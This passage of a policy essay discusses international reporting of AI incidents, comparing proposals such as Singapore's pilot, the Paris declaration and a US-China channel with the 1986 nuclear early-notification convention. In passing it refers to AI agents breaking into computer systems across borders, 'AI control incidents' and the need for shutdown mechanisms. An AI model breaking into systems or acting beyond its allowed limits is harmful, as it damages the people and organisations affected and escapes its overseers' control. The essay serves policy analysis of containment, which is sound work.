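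At the October meeting hosted by Norway and Finland, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made the most concrete proposal of the autumn, an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports his argument that most knowledge about the safety of leading models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also see failures. Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share. They would then look for secure ways to collect and exchange reports, and test the process before considering a wider system. Wong compared this with aviation, where investigators learn from near misses as well as accidents.

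Joining the pilot would be voluntary, and countries could withhold information for security or commercial reasons. According to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), Finland and Norway promised expert talks among interested countries but gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

A pilot is a sensible start because it would quickly show which categories officials misunderstand. It would catch a case like the port's, where the victim knows something is wrong, but fewer cases like the visa applications or the Medicare breach, which the victims learned of from the developers. The pilot should therefore collect reports from developers as well as users, which would be much easier if the United States took part.

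Both governments and developers signed the Paris declaration. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face and four other companies. The list has changed since the day of signing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which is not on the Dutch list.

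The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential". They want to align how they classify incidents, and they want companies and governments to share timely information, within and across the two groups, on serious cyber and AI control incidents and on early signs of serious harm. They have not agreed who would run this, only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They set no deadlines, thresholds or penalties.

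In another part of the Paris declaration, developers promise to build fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down the models under their control, including during training and internal use, where most of the 2026 incidents began. This is the declaration's most useful commitment for containment, but companies would still have to notice when a model needs to be shut down.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power. Google and Meta did not sign. Google's absence matters because it had publicly confirmed the Gemini break-ins only after a newspaper reported them.

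### Where the United States and China stand

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the Paris discussions, but neither the United States nor China signed the declaration. Both were among 86 countries that backed a broader statement without binding commitments after a summit in New Delhi in 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*.

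The United States and China have been more specific with each other. After Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, both governments announced a direct channel for incidents. The American announcement refers to "SI incidents", for "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, while the Chinese one refers to "AI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

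In November, Bessent said the plan would also have the United States and China exchange methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A longer report of his speech, with the same title and year, says Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

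By mid-November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should follow an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes these gaps and cites LaRoche's warning that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. It also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

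A hotline between governments is useful only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China declined the call. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the United States and China need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency. Engineers on both sides could build that habit by exchanging a test message every week and telling each other about minor real incidents when they happen.

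The US-China channel would do nothing for third countries. If an American AI agent broke into a Kenyan hospital's computers, neither government would have promised to tell Kenya.

### What the nuclear convention requires

The Soviet Union said nothing publicly for more than two days after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear power station noticed the radiation first. Five months after the explosion, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Wilkinson and colleagues use Chernobyl as an example of a disaster that made long-resisted rules possible.

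- **What countries must report:** an accident that releases radioactive material, or probably will, if the release has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for safety in another country. This covers reactors of any kind, fuel plants, waste stores and transport.
- **Whom they must tell:** the countries that are or may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, and the IAEA itself. The agency then informs other countries.
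- **What they must say:** the time, place and nature of the accident at once, then the probable cause, the size of the release, the weather and the protective measures, as far as they know them.
- **Who must be reachable:** a contact in each country and one at the IAEA, at all times.

A similar rule would work well for AI. A country would have to report an AI system under its jurisdiction if the system's actions had crossed a border, or might do so, and could affect safety in another country. This duty would not depend on how many people had died. The reporting country would notify the other country and a coordinator at the same time, so neither message would delay the other.

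States kept considerable discretion under the 1986 convention on notifying nuclear accidents. They must notify "forthwith", but the convention sets no limit in hours. The state where the accident happens judges whether the radioactive release could matter to other countries, and the IAEA cannot send inspectors to check. The duty to notify does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers declared that they would report those voluntarily.

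In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur naturally. No government reported an accident. Scientists who pooled the measurements concluded that the source was probably the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia, but Russia denied it. The levels in other countries were too low to harm anyone, so Russia might not have had to report a release even if the scientists were right.

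Europe at least knew that something had happened, because radiation sets off detectors in other countries whether or not the country responsible admits to a leak. An AI failure that leaves visa applications unfinished sets off no such detectors, so a notification treaty for AI would depend much more on honest reporting by developers. It would be hard to enforce unless the developers' home states could inspect their logs.

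### Drafting the agreement before the crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think binding global rules on AI are nearly impossible under present conditions, but that a crisis may briefly make them possible. Governments should therefore draft agreements in advance, because countries that haven't prepared will have to accept what others write.

Chatham House sets three conditions for such a draft. States must agree on its core in advance, including the main obligations, the wording and how they would carry it out. Other parts should be modular, so negotiators can choose those that fit the sector and the countries involved. Existing bodies should be ready to monitor and enforce the agreement at home and abroad. For AI, the core might be a duty to notify and a contact in every country, with separate modules for finance, health and stolen model weights.

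Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which reduces the use of certain gases that warm the climate. The draft had been ready for years before enough governments supported it. This shows a draft can remain usable for years, but climate diplomats were not working in an emergency.

The nuclear convention is better evidence for Chatham House's case. In January 1985, more than a year before Chernobyl, the IAEA published voluntary guidelines on which accidents countries should report and what information they should exchange. After the disaster, government experts built on these guidelines to draft the convention in about four weeks. The IAEA already existed, so nobody had to decide which body would receive the reports.

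Chatham House also recommends that governments prepare emergency powers at home. When a defined trigger occurs, officials could demand data quickly, restrict an AI system for a limited time and contact other countries, all subject to courts and transparency rules. Without these powers, officials may want to help a foreign government but lack the authority to do so.

Governments arguably need plans much more than a new institution. Australia already had institutions when OpenAI's email arrived, and a global agency's warning could have waited in the same inbox. After the 2004 tsunami, the UN and aid organisations agreed which existing organisation would lead on each kind of help in future emergencies, such as the World Health Organization on health, instead of creating a new relief agency. Governments could do the same for AI by naming who leads on containment, who speaks to the public and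 who calls other countries, and then practising the plan.

This argument is largely right about the first hours of an incident, when people use whatever contacts and powers they already have. It is weaker for slower work. Someone has to collect reports month after month and notice when ten countries have the same problem, and officials who open a plan only in an emergency won't do that. A few permanent staff at an existing organisation would be enough to start with.

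### Objections from governments and companies

A report about a flaw can help attackers exploit it. Through one programme, Microsoft tells selected security companies about flaws in its software shortly before it releases fixes. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese company from the programme for leaking this information. In 2025 hackers attacked its SharePoint software around the time it released fixes, and Microsoft investigated whether another leak had helped them. It then stopped giving sample attack code to companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, and sent them a more general description instead.

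Microsoft's answer would suit AI too. To stop an agent, country C needs the address of a server and a reason to suspend it, but not the instructions that made the agent misbehave. A coordinator could send the short warning to everyone and share the technical details only with those who must fix the flaw, at least until a fix is ready. Some information would still leak, and governments would have to weigh that against leaving other victims unwarned.

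Military incidents are harder to coordinate because governments tend to keep them secret. In August 2019, an explosion at a Russian missile test site killed at least five people and raised local radiation levels. Several Russian stations in the international network that detects nuclear tests then stopped sending data. Governments are unlikely to be more open about a military AI agent, but rivals have agreed to share information when secrecy could start a war. Under a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other, though not the rest of the world, immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. The planned channel between Washington and Beijing could have a similar clause for AI agents that attack the other side's systems by mistake, while a civilian coordinator handled all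 other incidents.

Although critics also complain that a global body would be too slow, it could relay warnings quickly because no government has to vote on them. The tsunami centre did this in 2004, and the World Health Organization did it with Ebola in 2026. Chatham House accepts the complaint for consensus-based talks, which it expects to be of little use during an emergency. Diplomats could negotiate the wording of a joint statement after the warning had gone out. To send the warning, a coordinator's duty officers would need standing permission to forward it without asking member governments, even if the country responsible objected.

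Countries and companies also fear, with reason, that they will suffer for being honest. South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and the government reported it promptly. Within days, dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa, although the variant was already spreading elsewhere. South Africa complained that it was being punished for being able to detect new variants, but the World Health Organization could not lift the restrictions.

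American pilots file many voluntary reports because they can trust a single government to keep its promise not to penalise them. No coordinator can make that promise on behalf of 190 governments. If a developer admits that its model broke into systems in six countries, one of those countries may ban the model or sue, even if the other five have agreed not to.

A legal duty to report is better than a promise of leniency, because a company stands out less when its competitors also have to report, as financial firms in the EU do. Governments could encourage prompt reports by fining concealment much more heavily than the incident itself. They could also agree to keep any restrictions in proportion to the danger, as states have under the International Health Regulations. A government angry enough about a break-in may restrict the model anyway, so some developers will still wait for legal advice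 before they report.
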